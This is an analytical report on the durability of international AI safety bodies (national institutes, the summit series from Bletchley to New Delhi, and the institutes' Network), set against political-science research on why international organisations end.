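# Why international bodies for AI safety last or lapse

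## What are these bodies, and how can one tell whether they have lasted?

Since 2023 governments have set up three kinds of body to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as any already in use. National AI safety institutes test these models. A series of global summits brings together ministers, heads of government and company executives every six to twelve months. A network links the institutes so that they can compare methods. Several of these bodies have already changed their name, purpose or leading member, so a working website is not enough to show that a body has lasted.

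### National institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Evaluators run a model through many tasks to see how it behaves, especially where misuse could do great harm, as in cyberattacks or making chemical and biological weapons. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type: technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute cannot order a company to hold a model back. It produces test results, research and guidelines, and represents its government in meetings with foreign counterparts.

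Some bodies outside this core are harder to classify. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models and represents the EU among the institutes, but it also regulates the European AI market, which no first-wave institute can do. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

National budgets pay for all this, and the sums differ widely. As of 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the American one and C$50 million for Canada's. They marked the funding for Japan and France as unclear.

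A government can end an institute it created, and how easily depends on the institute's legal basis. The US AI Safety Institute (here called the "US centre" because its name keeps changing) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre therefore had no statute of its own at that date, so an administration could reshape it without asking Congress to repeal one.

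### The summits

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in February 2026. Each host sets the agenda and chooses the title, so the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. The host also stages the event and is the first expected to pay for it.

The summit series has no formal members, but governments, companies and international organisations attend. Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026) describes a session in India whose main speakers were the Secretary-General of the United Nations, the president of Microsoft and a minister from Singapore. The summits mostly produce texts without legal force, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which set out the participating governments' shared view of the risks of frontier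 AI. No one has the authority to close the series, but it would stop if no government offered to hold the next meeting.

### The Network

At the Seoul summit several governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and similar offices from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the Network's first chair, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

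The founding document is a mission statement of about a page and a half, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on the day. It names four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing, possibly with joint tests;
- guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, meaning that countries at all levels of development get information and tools.

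Nearly every commitment in the statement is qualified. Members "intend" and "plan" to do things, "as appropriate" and in line with their own mandates. The statement sets no membership fee, creates no common budget or staff, and has no rules for how a member joins or leaves or how the Network might close. Each institute pays for its own part, and the Network lasts as long as enough of them keep taking part.

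Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, counts the Network among the most tangible results of the summits. She wants the Network to work with the United Nations' new scientific panel (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Unlike the Network, the panel is based on a resolution of the UN's member states.

### Formal and informal bodies

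Political scientists divide arrangements among governments into formal and informal ones. UIA's *Types of International Organization* quotes the three conditions that the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, the reference work in the field, sets for an intergovernmental organisation: a formal agreement between governments, at least three states as parties, and a permanent secretariat (the staff who run a body between its meetings) with continuing tasks. NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency meet these conditions, but the summits and the Network fall well short of them.

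*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) gives the standard definition of an informal international body. It requires an association of three or more states at a high political level, expectations that the members state openly but do not put in a treaty, and recurring meetings without a secretariat. The G20 fits this definition, as does the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries that follow a common policy on missile exports. The AI summits fit it reasonably well.

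The Network does not quite fit Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal body. They leave out networks of lower-level officials who settle technical questions and cannot commit their governments politically, which fairly describes a meeting of testing institutes. Their findings on how long informal bodies last therefore apply more directly to the summits than to the Network. In the rest of this report, "informal body" more broadly means a recurring arrangement among governments without a treaty and usually without a permanent secretariat, so it covers both the summits and the Network. The national institutes fall outside the division between formal and informal bodies, since each belongs to one government (or, in the EU's case, to one union).

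The difference between formal and informal bodies matters most when they end. To close a formal organisation, its members must terminate or replace the treaty, dismiss the staff and settle the accounts. The staff have strong reasons to resist. An informal body has no treaty and no paid staff. If a host withdraws or a chair does not send out invitations, the next meeting does not happen, though the members may say for years that it will. The body has then lapsed, meaning that its meetings and outputs have ended, without anyone having decided to end it.

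This makes it hard to date a body's end, even in hindsight. The Concert of Europe, which the great powers formed in 1815 after the Napoleonic Wars, is the oldest informal body that Vabulas and Snidal identify. Some historians think it had ended by 1822 or 1823. Vabulas and Snidal settle on 1856, and the end was beyond dispute only in July 1914. When no history of a body gives an end date, they wait for ten years without activity and then use the date of its last meeting. That rule is sensible for two centuries of data but useless for AI, because even if nothing had followed the first meeting at Bletchley, they could not apply it until November 2033.

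### A scale of outcomes

Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, offers faster tests. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorts organisations into three groups. A living one meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its mandate. A zombie keeps its offices open and meets now and then but gets little done. A dead one still exists on paper but never meets and shows no visible activity. Her later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), tracks meetings and outputs separately and compares both with the organisation's own past. If both hold steady or rise, the organisation is alive. Meetings that continue while outputs shrink point to stagnation. New kinds of output point to change, and a long fall in both meetings and outputs is decline.

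Gray's 2018 criteria assume a secretariat, an annual budget and permanent employees, so they need some adjusting for bodies that have none of these. It also helps to distinguish absorption from death. When the League of Nations took over the Conference of Ambassadors, an informal interwar body, the forum ended but its work moved to the League. With these changes, five outcomes cover the AI bodies and the bodies most similar to them.

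| Outcome | Meetings and documents | Budget and staff | Leading members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, original mandate | At least one meeting a year (for an institute, regular testing); new documents on the founding tasks | Steady or growing, or members still lend people and money | Attend, host and contribute |
| Active, changed mandate | As frequent, but the tasks or the stated purpose differ | May shift to the new tasks | Stay, perhaps on new terms |
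| Dormant | No meeting and no new document for a year or more, or meetings that yield nothing | Posts stay empty; a website or office remains | Send junior officials or nobody |
| Absorbed | Another organisation convenes and publishes | People, money or files move there | Take part through the new home |
| Dissolved | A formal decision ends them | Accounts close and staff leave | Take or accept the decision |

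An informal body that lapses without a decision to end it is classed as dormant, because it can come back, even after many years. By Gray's account, the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement of 1988, went dormant four months after its founding, met on and off until Libya refused the rotating presidency in 1994, and failed to hold a summit in 2001. In 2012 it met in full for the first time in eighteen years. Gray points out that dormancy can even be useful, because an idle organisation preserves legal authority and institutional memory at low cost, in case governments want them again.

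The scale measures only survival. It doesn't measure success, since an active body may achieve very little and a body may close because it has finished its job. The signs can also mislead when work moves out of public view. By November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. An outsider who counted only published documents would judge the centre nearly dormant, perhaps wrongly.

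### Why names settle little

A body's name and its work don't always change together. The World Bank began as a lender for reconstruction after the Second World War, lost most of that task to the Marshall Plan, and became a development institution in the 1960s while keeping its name. A body can also change its name and otherwise stay the same. Gray counts five successive versions of a cooperation scheme in Central Asia over about twenty years, and finds that struggling organisations often rename themselves in the hope of a fresh start. The body that had coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe changed both its name and its work in 1961, when it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and took on country reviews, data collection and development assistance.

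The US centre has been renamed twice, and only the first change is evidence of a new mandate. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary gave it a new assignment focused on security guidelines and voluntary industry standards. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second change matches an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order governs the wording of official communications and alters no statute, and that for now "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as the old term. The centre's allocation stayed at about $10 million a year through both changes. Staff departures, the lack of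 a permanent director and the missing reports are better evidence of trouble.

Official histories add to the confusion by using current names for earlier events. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the founding of the Network in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name not used until 2025.

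### The Network in 2024 and in 2026

As of November 2024, the Network had held one meeting, with the United States as chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* lists the mission statement, the findings of a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (material generated by AI), all of which accompanied the meeting. I therefore code the Network as active with its original mandate, though this means little so early because any body looks active at its launch.

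By 2026 there is more evidence. The US centre hosted a meeting of members in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they adopted a new name there, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain became coordinator. In February 2026 the Network published members' points of agreement about evaluation, together with open questions, and planned a further meeting at the summit in India. In July it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. The British institute, AISI, described that meeting in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Institutes in Singapore, Canada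 and France each published a paper on one of the open questions.

The Network easily meets the criteria for meetings and documents. Participation is a little harder to judge. The same ten members appear in every announcement, but they may not all have attended every meeting, and the AISI notice does not list who came to Seoul.

The members' stated mandate has changed. In 2024 they described themselves as organisations that aim to advance AI safety, explain the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. By the end of 2025 the stated purpose was the science of measurement, and the British announcement tied it to public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST gave the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The clearest sign of the change is a small detail in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*,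 the British notice of February 2026. The 2024 mission statement treated harm as the reason for testing, but the notice lists as unsettled whether evaluators should use "risk models" at all, meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm in the real world.

For 2026, the Network is better coded as "active with a changed mandate" than as active with an unchanged one. The British government called the change a "re-focus", and the Network's purpose has changed even where its tasks have not. The case for calling the mandate unchanged is that the July document covers testing practice and guidance, two of the four original areas, and keeps some of the inclusion aim by advising that models be evaluated across languages and cultures. The Network was active up to July, so under the one-year rule it would count as dormant only if it remained inactive until the summer of 2027.

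**Main dates, 2023 to December 2026**

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later becomes its AI Safety Institute | Araujo and colleagues |
| November 2023 | First summit, at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce institutes | Araujo and colleagues |
| Early 2024 | Japan sets up its institute; the EU launches its AI Office | Araujo and colleagues |
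| May 2024 | Seoul summit and statement of intent on AI safety science | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| November 2024 | Ten members launch the Network in San Francisco | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| 2025 | France hosts its turn in the series as the AI Action Summit | Araujo and colleagues |
| 2025 | The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute | UK government |
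| June 2025 | The US centre, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives a new assignment | NIST |
| December 2025 | The Network changes its name; Britain becomes coordinator | UK government |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit | Voice&Data |
| July 2026 | The UN's scientific panel issues its first assessment; the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI, in Geneva | Finlay |
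| July 2026 | The Network meets in Seoul and completes its first guidance document | AISI |
| November 2026 | The US centre, under its third name, has no permanent director and no longer publishes its research | ABC News |

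## What does research on older international organisations say about why they end?

The AI bodies are about three years old, too young to show what makes an international body last, but political scientists have studied older ones. Since 2018 they have gathered the founding dates, features and fates of more than five hundred formal intergovernmental organisations, the earliest from 1815, and looked for what the ones that ended had in common. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 (39%) of 561 organisations founded by 2005 had ended by 2015. Many of her colleagues had assumed that such organisations rarely end, and the political economist Susan Strange had titled a 1998 essay "Why do international organisations never die?"

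### Four theories and their predictions

Scholars who expected organisations to last had reasons for it, and each reason suggests a different cause when one of them does end.

Realists argue that strong states found organisations to serve their own interests, and drop or rebuild them when those interests or the balance of power change. Organisations should therefore end in clusters, around great wars and the fall of leading states. The European Commission for the Danube fits this pattern well. It had run navigation on the lower river since 1856, with its own ships, police and courts, and had survived the First World War. Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared the commission dissolved in 1940. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river and refused to restore the commission in its old form (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020,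 *What kills international organisations?*).

Functionalists, of whom Robert Keohane is the best known, argue that international organisations last because they are hard to replace. Negotiating a new organisation takes years, and nobody knows in advance how well it will work. A state will therefore put up with a mediocre organisation unless the gain from a better one outweighs the effort of building it. Organisations with elaborate treaties, courts and many members should be the hardest to replace. Age should also help, because governments build their own routines around an organisation they have used for decades. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, point out that this argument only explains why states don't swap one organisation for another. If states want no organisation at all, the effort that went into the old one gives them no reason to keep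 it.

A third group, the constructivists, looks at legitimacy. Members come to take an organisation for granted and stop asking what it does for them. The organisation is in danger when they no longer accept the ideas behind it. For instance, several African organisations had brought colonial powers and former colonies together to collect statistics or study agriculture. These organisations ended during decolonisation. Their work was routine and useful, but the new governments may have seen them as tools of foreign influence.

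Finally, organisations have employees who would lose salaries and pensions if they closed, so staff look for new work when a task runs out and for allies when a member attacks the organisation. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the agency's staff kept it running by lobbying other governments for money. If organisations last because their staff defend them, the ones with the most staff should end least often.

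These predictions overlap. Functionalists and constructivists both expect older organisations to be less likely to end. A large secretariat might last because its staff fight for it, or because the powerful states that pay for it want it to exist. A correlation between staff size and survival does not show which explanation is right.

### How to measure a lifespan that has not finished

Suppose two organisations ended after 5 and 10 years, while two others are still running after 20 and 30. An observer knows only that the lifespans of the second pair will exceed 20 and 30 years, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. The average lifespan of the two that ended is 7.5 years, which badly understates how long organisations in this group last.

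Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, also uses data from organisations that still exist. The four organisations have existed for a combined 65 years and two have ended, so the yearly risk of ending was 2 in 65, or about 3%. This is called the hazard rate, the chance that an organisation that exists at the start of a year will end during it. At a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, about 35 out of 100 organisations would remain after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 5%, about 60 would remain.

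Most of the studies here use a version called the Cox model, which in its simplest form is

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × e^(bx)

where x is a feature of the organisation, such as having a large staff (1) or not (0), and b is the coefficient that the researcher estimates. The baseline can rise and fall with age in any way. The feature multiplies it by e^b, the hazard ratio. A coefficient of −0.69 halves the hazard and one of +0.69 doubles it, so negative numbers go with longer lives. The percentages below are conversions of the published coefficients by this formula.

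Estimates of how long international organisations last depend heavily on whether they include organisations that still exist. Those that had ended by 2015 had lasted 23 years on average, by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count. Debre and Dijkstra included surviving organisations and estimated that half of all organisations last at least 65 years. Both studies find that the risk of ending is highest in the first few decades, but only 47 of the 561 organisations, about 8%, ended within ten years of their founding. The first AI institutes have now lasted three years, which would not be unusual for a formal organisation.

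### Membership and mandate

The number of members is one of the factors most consistently linked to survival. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, ten more member states are associated with about a 27% lower hazard of ending (the coefficient is −0.032 per member). She counted members at the end of an organisation's life, or in about 2015 if it still existed, and she concedes that causation may run the other way, since states join useful organisations and leave failing ones.

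The First World War allows a better comparison, because she could use membership figures from before the war. Of 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or within ten years of the peace. Those 16 had an average of 7 members in 1914, and the survivors had 14.

Her finding that global organisations outlast regional ones needs more care. Of the global organisations, 28% had ended, against 41% of the regional ones. The gap is much larger in the Cox model, where European organisations have seven times the hazard of global ones. But the model also has a separate variable for restricted membership, which most regional organisations have and most global ones lack. Its coefficient is strongly negative, which suggests that restrictions prolong an organisation's life, although the article's text reports the opposite. Because the two variables overlap so much, each coefficient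 is hard to interpret on its own, and the plain percentages are a safer guide.

The advantage of global membership also depends on what counts as an organisation's end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reran the model, counting organisations that had merged or handed their work to a successor as survivors. The European coefficient fell from 1.975 to 0.845, and no regional coefficient remained statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain each of them. Global membership seems to protect an organisation from replacement and merger more than from outright closure.

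A broad mandate also helps, though the evidence varies in strength. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's first model, general-purpose organisations such as the European Union had a hazard 56% below that of economic organisations. That result passes only the loosest usual test of significance, and her second model showed no clear advantage. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, ran a similar model on newer data and found a hazard 83% lower. The usual explanation is that an organisation with several tasks can drop one and continue the rest.

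This explanation does not easily account for technical organisations, which last despite their narrow mandates. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's two models, their risk of ending at any given time was 40% to 53% lower than that of economic organisations, and only 2 of 19 ended because of the First World War. The International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) still exist. Once every country has adopted a common standard for letters or weights, leaving it is difficult, and even governments at war seldom disagree strongly about postal rates. Technical organisations did worse than the rest only in the Great Depression, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that they ran out of money then.

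### Staff and rules

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's internal design affects its survival. They drew a random sample from the main dataset, balanced by region and policy field, and added the most prominent organisations it had missed, such as the UN and NATO. The final sample covered 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation.

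Secretariat size was the only design feature with a large and consistent link to whether an organisation died. Across four versions of the model, having more than 50 staff was associated with a 77% to 90% lower hazard of death (coefficients of −1.460 to −2.323). These estimates are rough, and in the main version, which covers the years since 1945, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 98% lower.

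A count of the whole population shows the same pattern. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 6 of the 126 organisations with at least 50 staff had died (5%), compared with 134 of the other 408 (33%).

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of their 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had ended. They coded these organisations as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some large organisations that ended may have been counted as small. The International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952, had employed nearly 2,900 international staff, but the standard yearbook had no figure for it. The six prominent organisations added to the sample had also all survived, which further inflates the effect. Correcting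 for these problems would probably shrink the gap between large and small organisations but not close it, since so few large ones have ended by any count.

Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between flexible rules and how long organisations last. They coded whether each founding treaty let members withdraw, allowed amendments or set an end date, left the mandate vague, or permitted majority votes. In the main model for the period since 1945, organisations with more of these features had a 13% higher hazard of ending, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The confidence interval runs from a hazard 63% lower to one more than three times as high, so flexibility could still have a substantial effect in either direction. Most treaties also contain the same standard clauses on withdrawal and amendment, which leaves little variation to learn from.

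Majority voting is a partial exception. Organisations that used it were more likely than others to end when young, but less likely to end later. The coefficients imply that this changed at about 12 or 13 years of age.

Replacement follows a different pattern from death. Organisations with strong formal powers, such as courts or arbitration, had about an 81% lower hazard of replacement, while staff size made no clear difference. Organisations whose members voted very differently from one another in the UN General Assembly were more likely to be replaced, but no more likely to die. This is good evidence for the functionalist argument, within the limits Debre and Dijkstra set for it.

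Only about half of the economic organisations Gray studied were functioning, and the rest were dead or dormant. She linked an organisation's vitality to the quality of its staff and their freedom to make policy, rather than to their number. A dormant organisation with an office and a payroll counts as a survivor in Debre and Dijkstra's data, so a large secretariat may protect an organisation partly by keeping it open even when it does little.

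A large staff does not always save an organisation. The Refugee Organization is the clearest example. The United States paid more than half of its budget, wanted to spend less, and saw the refugee problem in Western Europe shrinking. Dijkstra and Debre found no real campaign by the staff to save it. Its main assets were refugee camps, which had little other use. The League of Nations kept working through the Second World War, but the winners wanted a fresh start, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled in 1939, was hostile to it. When League officials came to the founding conference of the United Nations in San Francisco, they at first found no seats reserved for them.

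### War, depression and money

Organisations end in clusters, as realists predict. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni divided the years since 1900 into periods when the balance of power was stable and periods when it changed rapidly. Existing organisations ended at a rate of 27% per decade between 1939 and 1949, and 8% per decade between 1968 and 1978. None ended between 1924 and 1928.

Small organisations ended most often. In the period around the Second World War, 40% of organisations with fewer than ten members ended, compared with 15% of those with more than twenty. In the calmer decade after 1968, 15% of the smaller group ended and none of the larger group did.

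She also argues that upheaval is especially dangerous for young organisations. Her figures for the Second World War strongly support this: organisations less than ten years old ended at a rate of 55%, twice the overall rate. Her other periods support it less well. Around the First World War, young organisations ended at the same rate as all others (35%), and in the decade after 1989 they ended less often than average (10% against 18%). Young organisations are at greater risk over the long run, but whether a crisis adds to that risk seems to depend on the crisis.

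Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of war at all, which looks like a flat contradiction. The two studies measure different things. Debre and Dijkstra asked whether an organisation was more likely to die after any two of its own members had fought each other. A world war can ruin an organisation whose members are all on the same side, by cutting off its money or making travel impossible, and their variable would miss it. Their own cases also leave room for shocks. Only four organisations with large staffs died in their sample, and they trace three of these deaths to upheavals: the League, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation Comecon, and the commission that governed the occupied Rhineland after 1918. (Two years later they put the Rhineland commission's end down to an expired mandate, a reminder of how loose such verdicts are.)

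The case histories suggest that having its own income helps an organisation survive, which the statistics mostly don't capture. The Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 to handle German reparations. When the payments stopped in 1932, it turned to the other task in its statute, cooperation among central banks. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation, on the grounds that it had helped Germany during the war. The bank survived because European central bankers lobbied for it in Washington and because it had earned its own income throughout.

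Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expected organisations to do better in a crisis if they had central powers to monitor members and settle disputes. Her data gave only mixed support for this, and she now thinks financial independence may be what matters. When the International Bureau of Education ran short of funds in 1940, it issued postage stamps and used the money to send books to prisoners of war. It eventually distributed more than 600,000 books.

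### When members leave and rivals appear

International organisations were no more likely, on average, to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal, though departures such as Britain's exit from the European Union often lead to predictions of collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found this in a study of 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. Neither the number nor the share of departing members made a significant difference. Only 7% of the organisations that died had lost any member beforehand, and in about 40% of withdrawals the state later returned.

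An organisation's risk of dying depends on which members leave. After a founding member left, the hazard was about five times as high (coefficient 1.664), which fits the argument from legitimacy. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to nearly 20 times. In an average year 0.7% of organisations die, so five times the usual risk is still only about 4% a year.

The result is the opposite for economically powerful members. The coefficient is −36.989, which would mean that a powerful state's exit removes the organisation's risk of death altogether. A number this extreme usually means that no organisation in the group died in the year after the exit, so the model had no deaths from which to estimate an effect. The coefficient therefore does not measure how much a powerful state's departure helps. The case studies give more believable reasons why it may do little harm. The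 remaining members sometimes unite or reform the organisation, and the state that left sometimes returns.

If no organisation died after a powerful state left, then the deaths behind the founder effect all followed the exit of weaker founders. The finding would then be a poor guide to what happens when a founder that is also the main funder leaves.

Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, studied 534 organisations and found that the more an organisation's tasks resembled those of others, the more likely it was to survive. This contradicts the view that competition from other organisations is a threat, although several cases support that view. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics lost out to UNESCO, and the International Copyright Organization disappeared in 1971 when the new World Intellectual Property Organization took over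 its field.

This held only where the organisations had members in common, and the link was strongest where the most powerful states dominated both. Reinsberg concludes that such states like to have several organisations so they can take each question to the one that suits them. Another possible explanation is that governments set up many organisations in fields they care about, and keep them all going for the same reason. Debre and Dijkstra simply counted the organisations in the same field and region, and found no link with death and only a weak one with replacement. Perhaps rivals are more likely to take over an organisation than to cause its death.

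### Why the studies disagree about how many have died

The share of organisations that ended ranges from 10% to about half in these studies. Most of the difference comes from what each author counts as an end.

| Study | Organisations | What counts as an end | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018 | 561 | Closure, expiry, ten years of inactivity, replacement or merger | 39% |
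| The same data, without replacements and mergers | 561 | Closure, expiry, inactivity or unknown | 21% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 (sample) | Death, replacement or merger | 41% |
| The same sample, deaths only | 150 (sample) | Death | 24% |
| Dijkstra and Debre, all | 534 | Death | 26% |
| Dijkstra and Debre, major only | 153 | Death | 10% |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532 | Death | 26% |
| Gray | Economic organisations | Death or dormancy | About half |

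Excluding replacements and mergers, the general figures are fairly similar, at roughly a fifth to a quarter. In the table, "major" describes an organisation with at least half of all states as members, strong formal powers, or at least 50 staff.

Individual cases are harder to classify. Debre and Dijkstra use the Marshall Plan body that became the OECD as their example of a replacement. Dijkstra and Debre's later list of dead major organisations includes it because it has that status in the new edition of the underlying dataset. The same list includes a commission against pollution in the river Moselle, with a note that it still exists and has a working office in Trier.

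The Arab Maghreb Union is on the list too because its plenary has not met since 2007, but Gray treats the union's full meeting in 2012 as a revival. With only 21 organisations on the list, a few such classification decisions can change the result. The broad contrast between large and small organisations would still hold, but finer distinctions might not.

The apparent causes also depend on how a study defines an end. Weak formal powers and quarrels among members appear to raise the risk when replacement counts as an end, but when only death counts, staff size appears to matter and quarrels do not. Both definitions are valid, so advice on how to make a body last should specify which kind of end it is meant to prevent.

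### How far the findings apply to informal bodies

All of these datasets cover formal organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni deliberately left out informal arrangements, partly because their ends are hard to date. The datasets count an organisation as dead when its secretariat closes, even if ministers from the same countries keep meeting. Debre and Dijkstra's sample does include a few borderline cases, namely two organisations with no recorded staff and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 13 staff and through which 42 states coordinate controls on arms exports. But they compare organisations above and below 50 staff, and nearly every informal body falls below that line. The study therefore cannot show whether going from no staff to ten would make any difference.

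A deeper problem with the finding on staff is that strong states may give large secretariats to the bodies they already mean to keep. In a made-up example, powerful states care about 50 of 100 organisations. Whatever their staffing, 10% of these 50 will end, as will 40% of the other 50. Large secretariats go to 40 of the favoured organisations but only 10 of the neglected ones. Of the 50 organisations with large secretariats, 8 will end (16%), compared with 17 of the 50 without (34%). Large secretariats appear to halve the risk, although in this example they have no effect.

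Debre and Dijkstra claim only a correlation between staff and survival. The case histories are mixed. Staff helped the UN agency for Palestinian refugees survive the loss of American money, but the International Refugee Organization closed when its main funder lost interest, even though it had thousands of employees. A summit series that acquired a secretariat would gain employees with a reason to defend it, but not necessarily the backing that usually comes with a secretariat.

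The theories also apply better to some kinds of organisation than to others. Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude, in *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (2020), group informal bodies with networks of officials and public-private partnerships, all of which are easier to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based organisations. Functionalist theory therefore gives much less reason to expect them to last, because a government that tires of one can set up another without years of negotiation.

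But low costs can also help an informal body survive. Finance ministries have little reason to close a body that costs almost nothing to run, and members can change its purpose without amending a treaty. The theory explains why governments choose informal bodies, but it doesn't show whether they last longer than formal ones.

The direct evidence on informal bodies is thin, but it suggests that they last a long time. Vabulas and Snidal call the informal bodies in their dataset "remarkably durable", which Debre and Dijkstra note is puzzling if formal structure is what keeps a body going. Two features of the data probably make informal bodies look more durable than they are. The dataset includes only bodies that hold recurring meetings, so it leaves out initiatives that met once and then stopped. It also uses a ten-year rule for endings without a known date, so some bodies that stopped recently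 are still counted as active.

Their data also include high-level political forums such as the G20, which heads of government attend in person and would find awkward to abandon. Their definition leaves out networks of technical officials, and there is no comparable count of how many of those networks have ended, or how soon.

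## How has the AI summit series kept going without a treaty or a permanent secretariat?

Like the G20, the AI summits bring heads of government together without a treaty or a permanent staff. Governments have held four of them since November 2023, Switzerland has scheduled a fifth for June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has promised a sixth in 2028.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain wanted the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, to deal with the risks of the most capable AI models, and it kept the guest list short. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, lists the guests as the European Union and 27 countries, including China and the United States. All 28 signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a further statement on safety testing.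 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together in May 2024. They invited the same 28 participants and kept the format, except that the leaders met by video. The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, voluntarily promised to adopt safety frameworks and present them at the next summit. Safety was still the core of the agenda, though the hosts had also begun to discuss the benefits of advanced AI.

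France changed the summit much more. It expected over 90 countries in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and spread the programme over five themes: public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, describes this as a deliberate move away from safety and towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of the scientific report that the summits had commissioned to a side event.

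The main document of the third summit, in Paris, was the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, counted fifty-eight countries as signatories and found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks and no mention of the scientific report. The United States, the most powerful participant in the series, refused to sign. Its vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by handwringing about safety". Britain, which founded the series, also refused, but its government complained instead that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

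India, the first host from the Global South, held the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes India's approach as focused on inclusion and on putting principles into practice. The summit was far larger than its predecessors. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at about 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. A senior Indian official called the open admission a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

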